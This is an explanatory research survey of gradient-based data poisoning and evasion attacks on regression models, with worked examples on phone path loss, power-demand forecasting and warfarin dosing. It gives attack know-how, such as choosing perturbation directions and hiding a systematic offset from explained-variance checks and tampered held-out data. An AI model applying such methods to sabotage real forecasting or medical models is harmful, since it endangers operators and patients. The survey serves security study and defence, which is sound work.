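# Gradient-based data poisoning attacks on regression models

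## What does it mean to poison a regression model?

In a data poisoning attack, someone alters the records that a machine-learning model learns from, or adds new ones, so that the trained model performs worse or behaves as the attacker wants. Regression models predict a number, such as the load on a power grid, the price of a house, or the dose of a drug. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker uses the gradient of the model's error to decide how to change a record. For each number in the record, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change increases the error and how fast the error grows.

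Most research on poisoning concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, found only one earlier study of poisoning in regression. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, still describe the subject as little studied, although engineers use regression to monitor aircraft engines and drug companies use it to develop medicines.

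### A model fitted to four records

This example uses four phone users and the path loss for each, which is the amount by which the signal weakens between the antenna and the phone. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic short, but Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025) studied the same task on simulated 5G data in *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*. Losses are in bels (one bel is ten decibels).

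| User | Distance from antenna (metres) | Path loss (bels) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 11 |
| B | 100 | 12 |
| C | 300 | 13 |
| D | 300 | 14 |

Distance is the feature, or input, and path loss is the label, the number to predict. Real tables have more columns. The records of Legashev and colleagues, for example, also include coordinates, signal angles, arrival time and received power.

Training here means choosing a straight line that predicts loss from distance. A residual is the gap between a label and the line's prediction, and least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Because the table has only two distances, that line passes through the average loss at each, 11.5 bels at 100 metres and 13.5 at 300. The predicted loss is therefore 10.5 bels plus 0.01 for every metre, and every residual is plus or minus half a bel.

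A model's error on the records it was fitted to is a poor guide to its error on new ones, so modellers keep back a separate test set. Suppose the test set holds four other users, at 100, 200, 200 and 300 metres, with losses of 11, 12, 13 and 14. The line predicts 11.5, 12.5, 12.5 and 13.5. Each prediction misses by 0.5, so the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared misses, is 0.25.

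Whether 0.25 is good depends on how much the labels vary in the first place. The four test losses average 12.5 and have a variance of 1.25, which is also the MSE of a useless model that answers 12.5 every time. The measure known as R² compares the two:

R² = 1 − MSE / variance of the true values = 1 − 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.80

A perfect model scores 1 and the useless one scores 0. R² can also be negative, with no lower limit, because a model can be arbitrarily bad, according to the documentation of *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, a function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn. Researchers have not agreed on a standard error measure for regression. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021) argue for R² in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, but many studies report only the MSE or related measures.

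On a fixed test set, 1 − R² is proportional to the MSE, so a change in one is easy to convert into a change in the other. If an attack raises the MSE by 33%, 1 − R² grows from 0.20 to about 0.27, and R² drops from 0.80 to about 0.73. The same 33% increase would lower an R² of 0.99 only to about 0.987, which is easy to overlook. A fall in R² is therefore hard to interpret without the starting value.

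### Before training or after it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives the current official definitions in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025). In a data poisoning attack, the adversary controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies records. An evasion attack instead modifies the inputs to a trained model, without changing its parameters.

Forecasts of electricity demand are open to both evasion and poisoning. *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks on power grids and describes forecasting programs that fetch temperatures from an online weather service. An attacker who falsifies that feed by as little as one degree can make a trained model badly over- or underestimate the load. This is evasion, and it stops when the false feed stops. Poisoning alters the historical data used to train the model. The review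 cites experiments in which Liang, He and Chen altered the stored temperatures, loads, or both. A model trained on such data can make errors even when given accurate weather data, for as long as it stays in use.

An evader usually cares about one prediction. The 2025 paper *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* gives the example of a property owner who supplies false details to get a higher valuation. The lie changes the predicted price of one house but not the valuation model.

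In practice, the distinction between misleading a running model and poisoning its training data can be unclear, because many operators retrain their models on whatever the live system has recorded. Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, point out this problem in factories, where falsified sensor readings can mislead the current model and, once archived, poison its successor.

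NIST uses the term "availability attack" for poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs until people can no longer rely on it. Targeted poisoning changes the predictions for only a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack plants a trigger pattern during training and works only when a later input contains the same pattern, so the attacker must be able to influence both the training and the input. Nearly all the work on regression concerns availability attacks.

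Attackers who target regression models also choose between what Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call error-generic and error-specific attacks. Error-generic attacks aim for large errors of any kind, while error-specific attacks aim for a particular kind, such as overestimates. In the 5G case, Legashev and colleagues argue that the attacker gains most by raising predicted path loss, because the network may then cut off users whose signal is actually good enough.

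### What one bad record does

An attacker can alter existing records or add new ones, and can tamper with features, labels or both. Often either the features or the labels are easier to access. For example, if an outside laboratory assigns the labels, an attacker may control only the features, which NIST classifies as clean-label poisoning. The gradient-sign step changes every feature by the same small amount and leaves the labels unchanged.

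The calculation below uses the small table to compare these options. It refits the line to altered versions of the training data and scores each fitted line on the same four clean test users. The last column is the explained-variance score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the errors to the variance of the true values.

| Training data | Share altered or added | MSE | R² | Explained variance |
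|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 0% | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| User D's loss changed from 14 to 12 | 25% | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| User D's distance changed from 300 to 100 metres | 25% | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Fifth user added at 300 metres with a loss of 11 | 20% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Every loss raised by 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

One false label more than triples the squared error, and one false distance raises it by almost as much. The three attacks on a single record use only distances and losses that already occur in the table, so a check for impossible values would catch none of them. One record in four is a large share, however. In a table of a hundred thousand rows, one record with such ordinary values would go unnoticed.

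The bottom row is a different sort of damage. Raising every training label by half a bel lifts the whole line by half a bel, and every prediction with it. The MSE doubles and R² falls to 0.60, yet the explained-variance score does not move. The reason is that the MSE has two parts:

MSE = variance of the errors + (average error)²

R² counts both the variance of the errors and their average, while the explained-variance score counts only the variance. With an average error of 0.5, the explained-variance score leaves out 0.5² = 0.25. Dividing that by the label variance of 1.25 gives 0.20, which is the whole gap between 0.60 and 0.80. The two scores agree when the errors average out to zero, as scikit-learn notes. Its page for *explained_variance_score* warns that the score ignores systematic offsets and recommends R² in most cases. The warning matters for poisoning because an attacker who pushes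 all predictions in the same direction produces mainly an offset, which an operator who watches only the explained-variance score could miss.

### What the attacker knows and controls

The harm an attack does depends heavily on how much researchers assume the attacker knows. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the training data, the type of model and its settings, black-box if the attacker knows almost nothing about them, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge falls in between. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but researchers study them to find out how much harm an attack could do at worst.

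Researchers use the term "black-box" for attackers with different amounts of knowledge. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), the earlier study that Müller and colleagues had found, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues apply it to their weaker attacker, who knows the features and the learning algorithm and lacks only the actual training data and the trained parameters. The black-box attacker of Müller and colleagues does not even know what kind of regression model the victim uses. Both attackers can gather a substitute data set from the same field. The attacker of Jagielski and colleagues can use it to train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim's, and compute gradients on that.

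Three limits define what the attacker can change. The perturbation size, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any one feature. It must be read in that feature's units, since an ε of 1 is tiny for a distance in metres but implausibly large for an arrival time in seconds. The poisoning fraction, p, is the share of the final training set that the attacker has altered or added. The final set includes the added records, so adding one record to four existing ones makes p 20%, not 25%. The third limit is the range of values that features and labels may take. Jagielski and colleagues rescale every feature and label to lie between 0 and 1 and keep the poison inside those bounds. Müller and colleagues justify such a rule by noting that a room temperature of −400 °C would reveal the attack.

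Researchers disagree about how large p can plausibly be. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier work rarely went above 20%, because an attacker can usually control only a small share of contributors and because at higher rates there may be no accurate model left to learn. One medical data set supports the low figure. Müller and colleagues point out that 59 contributors built the standard collection of records for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, so the average contributor supplied 1.7% of it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues object that higher rates are plausible for sensors. A plant tends to buy its devices from a few suppliers, the devices share the same security holes, and an attacker who has broken into one can break into many more with little extra effort. Such an attacker may well prefer to alter many records slightly, since a few wild ones would stand out. Both sides seem right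 about their own kind of data, and a result obtained at a high p is much more relevant to a fleet of identical sensors than to a consortium of hospitals.

*Research on Data Poisoning Attack against Smart Grid Cyber–Physical System* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on sensor data. Small computers at the edge of a power grid temporarily store readings from field devices and use them to keep updating a regression model. The attacker poses as one of these devices and does not need to break into the control room. The attacker knows the learning algorithm and can see the readings currently stored, but does not know the model's parameters and never sees the complete training data. The attacker can change the features and labels of a limited number of readings, but not the training procedure. Under the NIST scheme, this is a gray-box attack.

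### No boundary to cross

Much of the theory of these attacks comes from classification, and some of it does not fit regression. A classifier divides its inputs with decision boundaries, and an attack on an input succeeds only when it pushes that input across one. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) points out that even a large change in the numbers inside a classifier may leave the predicted class unchanged, whereas in regression the numerical output is the answer, so any change in it counts.

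This makes a robust regression model harder to define. A good classifier should give the same answer when its input changes slightly, but a good regression model should change its prediction, because a user who moves ten metres further from the antenna loses some signal. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) makes this point and says it is unclear how to adapt the provable defences built for classifiers. In later work on evasion, *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) states that regression has no natural margins, so it searches for the input within a set distance that causes the largest deviation. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) seeks to guarantee that the prediction stays within a safe margin, but someone has to choose that margin.

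Regression also differs from classification in that its labels are numbers. An attacker can change a numerical label by any amount within the permitted range, whereas falsifying a class label means replacing one category with another, such as "cat" with "dog". This gives the attacker finer control and lets them use gradients to adjust the label. Jagielski and colleagues adjust each poisoned record's label and features together, while earlier attacks on classifiers fixed the label at the start.

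The damage from poisoning is a matter of degree. A one-third increase in MSE may be harmless in one application and dangerous in another, so acceptable error has to be judged case by case. For warfarin, Müller and colleagues follow earlier medical work and count a predicted dose as acceptable if it is within 20% of the right one. This lets them report how many patients' doses an attack pushes outside that range, which is more useful to a doctor than the squared error.

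## How does the gradient-sign step work when the model predicts a number?

The gradient-sign step began as a way to fool image classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, and later papers shorten this to FGSM. The attacker takes a finished model and an input x, and replaces the input with

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

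Here J is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient, with one entry per feature. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry: +1 if raising that feature would raise the loss, −1 if it would lower the loss, and 0 if it would leave the loss unchanged. Every feature with a nonzero gradient therefore moves up or down by ε.

This crude rule works very well on some models. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Their model confused handwritten 3s and 7s only 1.6% of the time, but a step of 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

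### Why the sign is the best single step

Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most ε. For a small change, the loss rises by about

g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

where gᵢ is the gradient for feature i and dᵢ is the change to that feature. The terms do not interact, so the attacker gets the largest total by making each term as large as possible. That means setting dᵢ to +ε where gᵢ is positive and to −ε where it is negative. The size of gᵢ determines how much a feature contributes to the damage, but it has no bearing on how far the feature should move.

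Small changes to many features can add up to a large change in the prediction. In a linear model with 20 features, each with a weight of 0.05, changing every feature by ε = 0.1 moves the prediction by 0.1 if all the changes push it the same way. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel and the prediction typically moves by only about 0.022. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the same reason why random noise is a weak substitute for a real attack.

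The best step depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. If the attacker instead has a fixed total amount of change to share among the features, all of it should go to the feature with the steepest slope. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) describes the equivalent for images, an attack on a single pixel. This limit may be more natural for someone tampering with a table, since one column is often easier to falsify than all of them. The gradient-sign step also ignores differences in how far an evader has to move each feature. In data on wine quality, *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* found that a small change in chlorides was enough to fool the model, while the alcohol content had to change considerably.

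### The step for squared error

For a regression model f, the usual loss is the squared error, J = (f(x) − y)², where y is the label. Let r be the residual f(x) − y, which is positive when the prediction is too high. The chain rule gives

∇ₓJ = 2r · ∇f(x)

and therefore

sign(∇ₓJ) = sign(r) · sign(∇f(x))

The factor sign(∇f(x)) is the direction in which each feature must move to raise the prediction. Multiplying by sign(r) keeps that direction if the prediction is already too high and reverses it if the prediction is too low, so the prediction moves further from the label in both cases. The step doesn't depend on the size of the residual, so a record that the model predicts almost perfectly moves as far as one it predicts badly. Absolute error would lead to the same step because its gradient has the same signs.

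A linear model has the form f(x) = w·x + b, with one weight per feature, so its slope is w everywhere. The step shifts the prediction by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or ε‖w‖₁ for short, and the squared error grows from r² to

(|r| + ε‖w‖₁)²

Ribeiro and Schön (2022) proved in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* that, for a linear model, no other change within the limit produces a larger error. For a neural network, the step is an approximation, which is good only if the slope stays roughly constant over a distance of ε.

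Averaging over many records gives the effect on the MSE:

new MSE = old MSE + 2ε‖w‖₁ × (mean absolute error) + (ε‖w‖₁)²

When ε is small, the middle term dominates, so the damage grows in proportion to ε and to the size of the model's existing errors.

An accurate model can still be vulnerable to attack. Ribeiro and Schön construct a case with m features, each of which carries a little information about the label. As m grows, the error on clean data falls towards zero, but the error under attack grows without limit because ‖w‖₁ equals √m. This growth depends on the features getting smaller as m increases, which makes a fixed ε larger relative to each feature. If the features are all rescaled to a variance of 1, ‖w‖₁ stays at about 1.4 for any m, and the error under attack no longer grows with m.

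The step fails when the residual is exactly zero, because the gradient is then also zero and the record does not move, even though a move in either direction would create an error of ε‖w‖₁. This happens with training records that a large model has fitted perfectly, and with every record if an attacker who does not know the labels substitutes the model's own predictions. Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, avoid the problem by computing the step from the model's slope alone. They then try the step in both directions and keep whichever result is further from the label.

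### Pushing errors outward or all one way

The step derived above is the error-maximising step, which pushes each prediction further from its own label. An attacker can also leave out the sign of the residual and use

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇f(x))

for every record. This is a directed step, and it raises all the predictions, whatever their labels. With a minus sign in place of the plus, it lowers them all.

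The line fitted to the four phone users predicts 0.01 bels more path loss for every metre of distance. With an ε of 10 metres, either step therefore moves each prediction by 0.1 bels. The table compares the two steps on the four clean test users, with the line unchanged.

| Distance (metres) | True loss (bels) | Error before | Error after error-maximising step | Error after directed step (upward) |
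|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 200 | 12 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 200 | 13 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 300 | 14 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| **MSE** | | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| **Average error** | | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |

The error-maximising step raises the MSE by 44% and lowers R² from 0.80 to 0.71. The directed step makes two predictions worse and two better, so R² hardly changes (0.79), but the predictions are now too high on average. An inequality in Ribeiro and Schön's paper implies that if a linear model's errors average zero before either step, the MSE after the error-maximising step is at most twice the MSE after the directed one.

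The error-maximising step suits an attacker who wants large errors in either direction. The directed step suits one who profits from errors in a single direction, such as the property owner seeking a higher valuation. Legashev and colleagues also set the signs of the gradient to control the direction of the error. In *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019) studied models that estimate a quantity from brain recordings. They instead looked for the smallest change that would push the output at least a chosen amount above or below the truth.

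The directed step needs only the slope of the model, but the other step also needs the sign of the residual, which the attacker cannot compute without the true label. An evader often does not have that label. For example, someone who falsifies today's readings to spoil a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand does not yet know tomorrow's demand. A poisoner who tampers with an archive can normally get the labels from it. However, the figures in the table hold only while the weights stay fixed, and training on altered records changes the weights.

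### Many small steps

A neural network's slope varies with its input, so a direction that raises the loss at x may no longer do so a short distance away. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) therefore replaces the single step with several small ones. Its basic iterative method (BIM) moves every feature by a small amount α, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and moves again. After each move, it clips any feature that is more than ε from its original value.

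Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied a similar method called projected gradient descent (PGD). In their experiments, they started PGD from a random point within ε of the original input and then took the same kind of small steps. On two standard sets of images, the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps, and the final losses were very similar across 100,000 random starts. They took these results as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD.

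Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are easy to fool because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by measuring how often the slope changes between an image and its altered version. The slope changed more often along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. This contradicts the linear explanation, although the gradient-sign step still works. It also helps explain why recomputing the gradient along the way can improve the result, since a single step relies on a slope that may change before the step ends.

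Iteration doesn't help on a linear model with a single output, because the slope is the same everywhere and each small step enlarges the residual without changing its sign. BIM therefore repeats the same move until it reaches the limit. Ten steps of one metre take a phone user from 100 to 110 metres, exactly as one step of ten metres would. PGD's random start does help when the residual is zero, because it creates a residual for the later steps to enlarge. If the residual is small, though, the random start can flip its sign, so that the later steps move the record in the wrong direction and the attacker does slightly worse than with a single step.

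This argument does not extend to linear models with many outputs. In *Fre-CW*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked DLinear, a linear model that forecasts 96 future values at once, to bring its forecasts close to a target 10% above the truth. On one hourly dataset, the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the target was 0.371 before the attack. One gradient-sign step reduced it to 0.308, and PGD reduced it to 0.279. A change that brings one of the 96 values closer to its target can push another away, and a full-sized step can overshoot, so it helps to adjust the change over several steps. Feng and colleagues reduced the difference further, to 0.254, by optimising the altered input directly and adding a penalty based on the frequencies in the series.

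### Models without a usable slope

A decision tree splits the data at thresholds and predicts a constant within each group. For the phone users, a tree with a single split at 200 metres would predict 11.5 bels below the threshold and 13.5 above it. Moving a user from 100 to 110 metres leaves the prediction unchanged, while moving one from 195 to 205 raises it by 2 bels. The slope is zero on either side of the threshold and undefined at it, so the gradient-sign formula gives no direction.

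Attackers have two main ways around this. The first, called transfer, is to compute the step on a surrogate that has gradients, such as a neural network, and hope that the altered records also mislead the tree. *Adversarial Example Attack Analysis of Low-Dimensional Industrial Control Network System Dataset* reports that transfer worked on data from a gas system against every type of model tested, including decision trees and random forests. The models seem to have been classifiers, so the result is only indirect evidence about regression trees.

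The attacker can instead query the model. Mądry and colleagues call an attack "zero order" if it evaluates the model on chosen inputs without seeing its gradients. A simple version raises and lowers each feature in turn and notes which change increases the error. This takes two queries per feature for each record, and on a tree the trial changes must be large enough to cross a threshold. *A novel adversarial attack method for time series regression* describes another attack that needs only the model's outputs, and applies it to models that monitor industrial equipment. The attack still worked on models hardened with one well-known defence, but lost some of its advantage against a hybrid form of adversarial training, in which the model also learns from attacked examples.

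### Attacks on finished regression models

The experiments below all use evasion attacks. They show how sensitive regression models are to the gradient-sign step, but do not measure the effect of poisoning.

Gupta and colleagues used tabular data, including a large set of flight records. Their neural network refined an initial estimate of each flight's time en route, using features such as distance, speed and departure delay. With the features scaled to a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.1, the attack raised the mean absolute error from 0.0092 to 0.0311. Random up-or-down changes of the same size raised it only to 0.0130, so the attack added almost six times as much error as choosing directions at random.

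Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, applied FGSM and BIM to forecasting. They trained three kinds of neural network on hourly electricity readings from one household and attacked the forecasts for the final year. With an ε of 0.2, FGSM raised the root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the MSE) by 11% to 20%, and BIM raised it by 22% to 26%. In MSE, the increases are roughly 23% to 44% for FGSM and 48% to 59% for BIM. Individual forecasts could change far more. For one hour, the forecast fell from 2.10 kilowatts to 1.36 under FGSM and to 0.37 under BIM.

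Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, used the same household's data and found much greater damage. With an ε of 0.1, FGSM raised the RMSE by 128% and BIM by 166%. With an ε of 0.2, FGSM raised the RMSE of their LSTM by 298%, compared with 12% for Mode and Hoque's LSTM. Krishan and colleagues averaged the readings by day, which smooths out much of the variation. A likely reason for the gap is that their clean error was small, so a given shift in the forecast raised it by a larger percentage. Differences in how the two teams scaled the features may also have contributed.

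In the abstract of their 2024 paper, Krishan and colleagues describe the attack as poisoning the training inputs. But in their experiments they altered the test inputs of a model that was already trained, so their figures are not results of poisoning.

Others have adapted the method to particular fields. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2021) extended attacks on wireless classifiers to a regression network that divides transmission power among users. Legashev and colleagues also cite *Adversarial Attacks on Regression Systems via Gradient Optimization* (Kong and Ge, 2023), which presents two attack algorithms. Work on tabular data still leans towards classification. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compared five attacks on eleven tabular data sets, all with classification tasks.

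An attacker can also choose when to attack. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) altered fewer than 10% of the time steps in a live stream of electricity data and reported errors up to 2.42 times those from an attack that does not choose its moments. This comparison is doubtful for the household data, because the errors listed for the other attack match those that Krishan and colleagues published for a different kind of network and for daily instead of minute-by-minute readings. The timing also affects the comparison, since the attack strikes when the model's prediction interval, its range of likely values, is unusually wide. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues treat a wide interval as a sign of confidence, but it normally means that the model is uncertain. Forecasts at those moments may well be poor even without an attack, so the ratio probably overstates the effect of the timing.

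## What does a model learn from gradient-sign perturbed records?

To use the gradient-sign step for poisoning, an attacker trains a model on clean records, uses its gradients to shift the records' features by up to ε, and leaves the labels unchanged. The victim then trains a new model on the altered records, and the increase in error on a clean test set measures the attack's effect. The attacker computed the changes for the first model, but the victim fits new weights that can compensate for much of the change, so an input that causes large errors in a trained model may not be an effective poison.

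### Retraining on the four phone users

The table shows the training records of the four phone users after each kind of step, with an ε of 10 metres. The original line predicts 11.5 bels at 100 metres, which is too high for user A and too low for user B. The error-maximising step therefore moves A away from the antenna and B towards it, while the directed step moves all four users away.

| User | Path loss (bels) | Original distance (metres) | After error-maximising step | After directed step (upward) |
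|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| B | 12 | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| C | 13 | 300 | 310 | 310 |
| D | 14 | 300 | 290 | 310 |

After the error-maximising step, least squares fits a line of 10.62 bels plus 0.0094 per metre, slightly flatter than the original 10.5 plus 0.01. The MSE on the four clean test users rises from 0.25 to 0.28. Applying the same step to the finished model's test inputs instead raised it to 0.36. The 0.28 overstates the harm, because these four users' losses happen to rise faster with distance than the original line does, so any flattening adds extra error.

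After the directed step, the line is 10.4 bels plus 0.01 per metre. The slope is unchanged, but every prediction is 0.1 bels lower. The MSE is 0.26, the same as when the attacker moved the test inputs, but the predictions are now too low on average instead of too high.

### Why the error-maximising step loses most of its force

A calculation for a large data set removes the quirks of the four users. Suppose the label is y = x + e, where the feature x has a variance of 1 and the noise e is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. A model trained on clean data predicts x, so its MSE is 0.25 and its R² is 0.80. Its residual is −e, and the error-maximising step with ε = 0.1 gives

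x′ = x − 0.1 · sign(e)

If the model is already trained, each absolute error grows by 0.1. The mean absolute error was 0.399, so the MSE rises 36%, from 0.25 to 0.25 + 2 · 0.1 · 0.399 + 0.01, or about 0.34.

If the victim instead trains on the altered records, the slope is the covariance of x′ and y divided by the variance of x′:

slope = (1 − 0.1 · 0.399) / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.951

On clean data, a slope that is off by 0.049 adds 0.049² to the MSE, raising it by only 1%, to about 0.252.

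| Model | Test records | MSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean records | Clean | 0.250 | 0.80 |
| Trained on clean records | Perturbed | 0.340 | 0.73 |
| Trained on perturbed records | Clean | 0.252 | 0.80 |
| Trained on perturbed records | Perturbed | 0.337 | 0.73 |

The last row shows what an operator would see after testing the model on held-out records from the tampered archive. The model looks badly damaged, although it works almost perfectly on clean inputs.

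Poisoning does 1% damage, compared with 36% for changing a trained model's inputs, because poisoning changes only the weights. Changing the inputs adds to errors the model already makes, so the damage is roughly proportional to ε. The clean weights, however, already give the lowest possible error on clean data, and near that minimum a small change in the weights raises the error roughly in proportion to the square of the change. Doubling ε to 0.2 raises the damage from changed inputs from 36% to 80%, but raises the damage from poisoning about fivefold, from 1% to 5%.

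### Wider tables are more vulnerable

With a single feature, the step looks weaker than it would be on a table with many columns. For least squares on a large sample in which the attacker alters every record, the clean MSE rises by

(m + δᵀw)² · q / (1 + q)²

Here m is the original model's mean absolute error, w is its weight vector, and δ is the step, which changes each feature by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. The step shifts a prediction by δᵀw = ε‖w‖₁. The quantity q = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, measures the step relative to the spread of the data. For uncorrelated features with a variance of 1, q is ε² times the number of features. The formula assumes the residuals are symmetric around zero and independent of the features.

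The next table keeps ε at 0.1 and the noise unchanged. In every row, the features together explain the same share of the variance in the labels.

| Features (uncorrelated, variance 1) | Rise in MSE when the finished model's inputs are perturbed | Rise in clean MSE after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One useful feature | 36% | 1% |
| One useful feature and 19 useless ones | 36% | 14% |
| Twenty equally useful features | 223% | 40% |

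The middle row is the most surprising. A model fitted to real data gives useless features tiny weights instead of exact zeros, so the gradient-sign step still moves those features by the full ε. This hardly affects the original model's predictions, because it gives those columns almost no weight. But in the altered records, each of the 19 useless columns is weakly correlated with whether the label lies above or below the original model's prediction. A model retrained on these records fits that correlation and gives each useless column a weight of about 0.04, which only adds noise to its predictions on clean data.

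Correlated features can have a similar effect. If two features have a correlation of 0.9 but weights of opposite sign, the step moves them in opposite directions, although they usually vary together in real records. In that case q is 0.2, as high as for twenty independent features. If the weights have the same sign, q is only about 0.01.

All these figures are for an attacker who alters the whole training set. If the attacker alters a random 10% of the records, the 40% in the bottom row falls to about half a percent.

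### The link to errors in variables

Statisticians know a milder version of this problem as errors in variables, which means fitting a regression to features that contain measurement errors. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* gives the standard result for one feature. If the recorded value is the true value plus an independent random error, the slope shrinks towards zero by the factor

variance of the true values / variance of the recorded values

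In the one-feature example, random errors of plus or minus 0.1 would give a slope of 1 / 1.01, or 0.990. The poisoned slope of 0.951 has the same denominator, so the rest of its shrinkage comes from the numerator, because the attacker correlates each error with the label noise. Random errors would raise the clean MSE by about 0.04%. The attacker's choice of directions makes that increase roughly 25 times as large, though still small.

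The same paper describes Berkson error, which occurs when the true values scatter around the recorded one, for example when researchers assign everyone in an area that area's average radon exposure. Berkson error leaves the slope unbiased. The gradient-sign step can bias it, because the attacker starts from the true value and adds to it. *Does Timing Matter?* compares the two kinds of error in simulated sets of 50 points. The regression always fit the mismeasured values less well than the true ones, even when the slope was about right. A poor fit to the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the wrong weights.

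Errors in the features can flatten a relationship, but they can also distort it in other ways. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists the belief that they can only flatten it among its misperceptions, since the errors may be correlated with each other or with other variables. In nutrition research, *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* notes that when several variables are measured imprecisely, the estimated effect of the main one can be biased in any direction. The example with 19 useless columns shows both effects, since the useful weight shrinks from 1 to 0.96 and the useless columns gain weights they should not have.

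The flatter line is the best linear predictor for future inputs that contain the same errors as the training data. The attack does harm because the model later receives clean inputs instead.

### The directed step works backwards

The directed step adds the same δ to every record the attacker alters. Suppose the attacker alters a random fraction p of the training set, and write c for p(1 − p). The clean MSE then rises by

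(δᵀw)² · (p² + c²q) / (1 + cq)²

The p² term comes from a constant offset in the predictions, and the c²q term comes from changes in the weights. If the attacker alters every record, c is zero, so the weights do not change and only the intercept shifts.

The table applies the formula to the model with twenty equally useful features, again with an ε of 0.1.

| Share of records altered | Average error on clean data | MSE | R² | Explained variance |
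|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | −0.04 | 0.252 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50% | −0.21 | 0.298 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 100% | −0.45 | 0.450 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The explained-variance score barely changes under the attack, because nearly all the damage is a constant offset, which the score doesn't measure. If the attacker has altered every record, testing on a held-out part of the tampered data won't reveal the attack either. Those records contain the same shift, so the model's MSE on them is still 0.25.

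The average errors are negative because training on the perturbed records shifts predictions in the opposite direction to the perturbation. The attacker changed the features so that the original model would predict higher values, but left the labels the same. The new model learned to associate the changed features with the old labels, so it predicts too low when it receives clean features. An attacker who wants overestimates, such as the one in the 5G experiment of Legashev and colleagues, must therefore perturb the training features towards lower predictions.

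The directed step often does more damage than the error-maximising step, although it does less in attacks on a finished model. With twenty useful features and every record altered, the directed step raises the clean MSE by 80%, compared with 40% for the error-maximising step. With one useful feature, the figures are 4% and 1%. When most of the features are useless, the error-maximising step does more damage, adding 14%. The directed step still adds only 4%, because a constant shift in a useless column carries no information about the label.

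### Adversarial examples as poisons for classifiers

Research on image classifiers seems to contradict the small effects above. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) also perturbed training inputs and kept the labels. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and used 250 steps of PGD to perturb every training image by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. A new network of the same type, trained on these images, classified 6.25% of clean images correctly, down from 94.56% and below the 10% expected from random guessing. Random noise of the same size reduced accuracy only to 90.52%.

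A single gradient-sign step was much weaker, leaving that network's accuracy at 76% and the accuracy of four other types of network between 47% and 75%. The poison grew steadily stronger with more steps, and accuracy fell to 17% with 50 steps and 10% with 100.

The poisoned network classified 99.99% of the perturbed training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the same images without the perturbation. Fowl and colleagues attribute this gap to features of the wrong class. When an attacker perturbs a picture of a dog until a network classifies it as a cat, the picture gains faint patterns that networks use to recognise cats. The picture is still labelled "dog", so a network trained on such pictures learns to associate those patterns with dogs. It then classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs.

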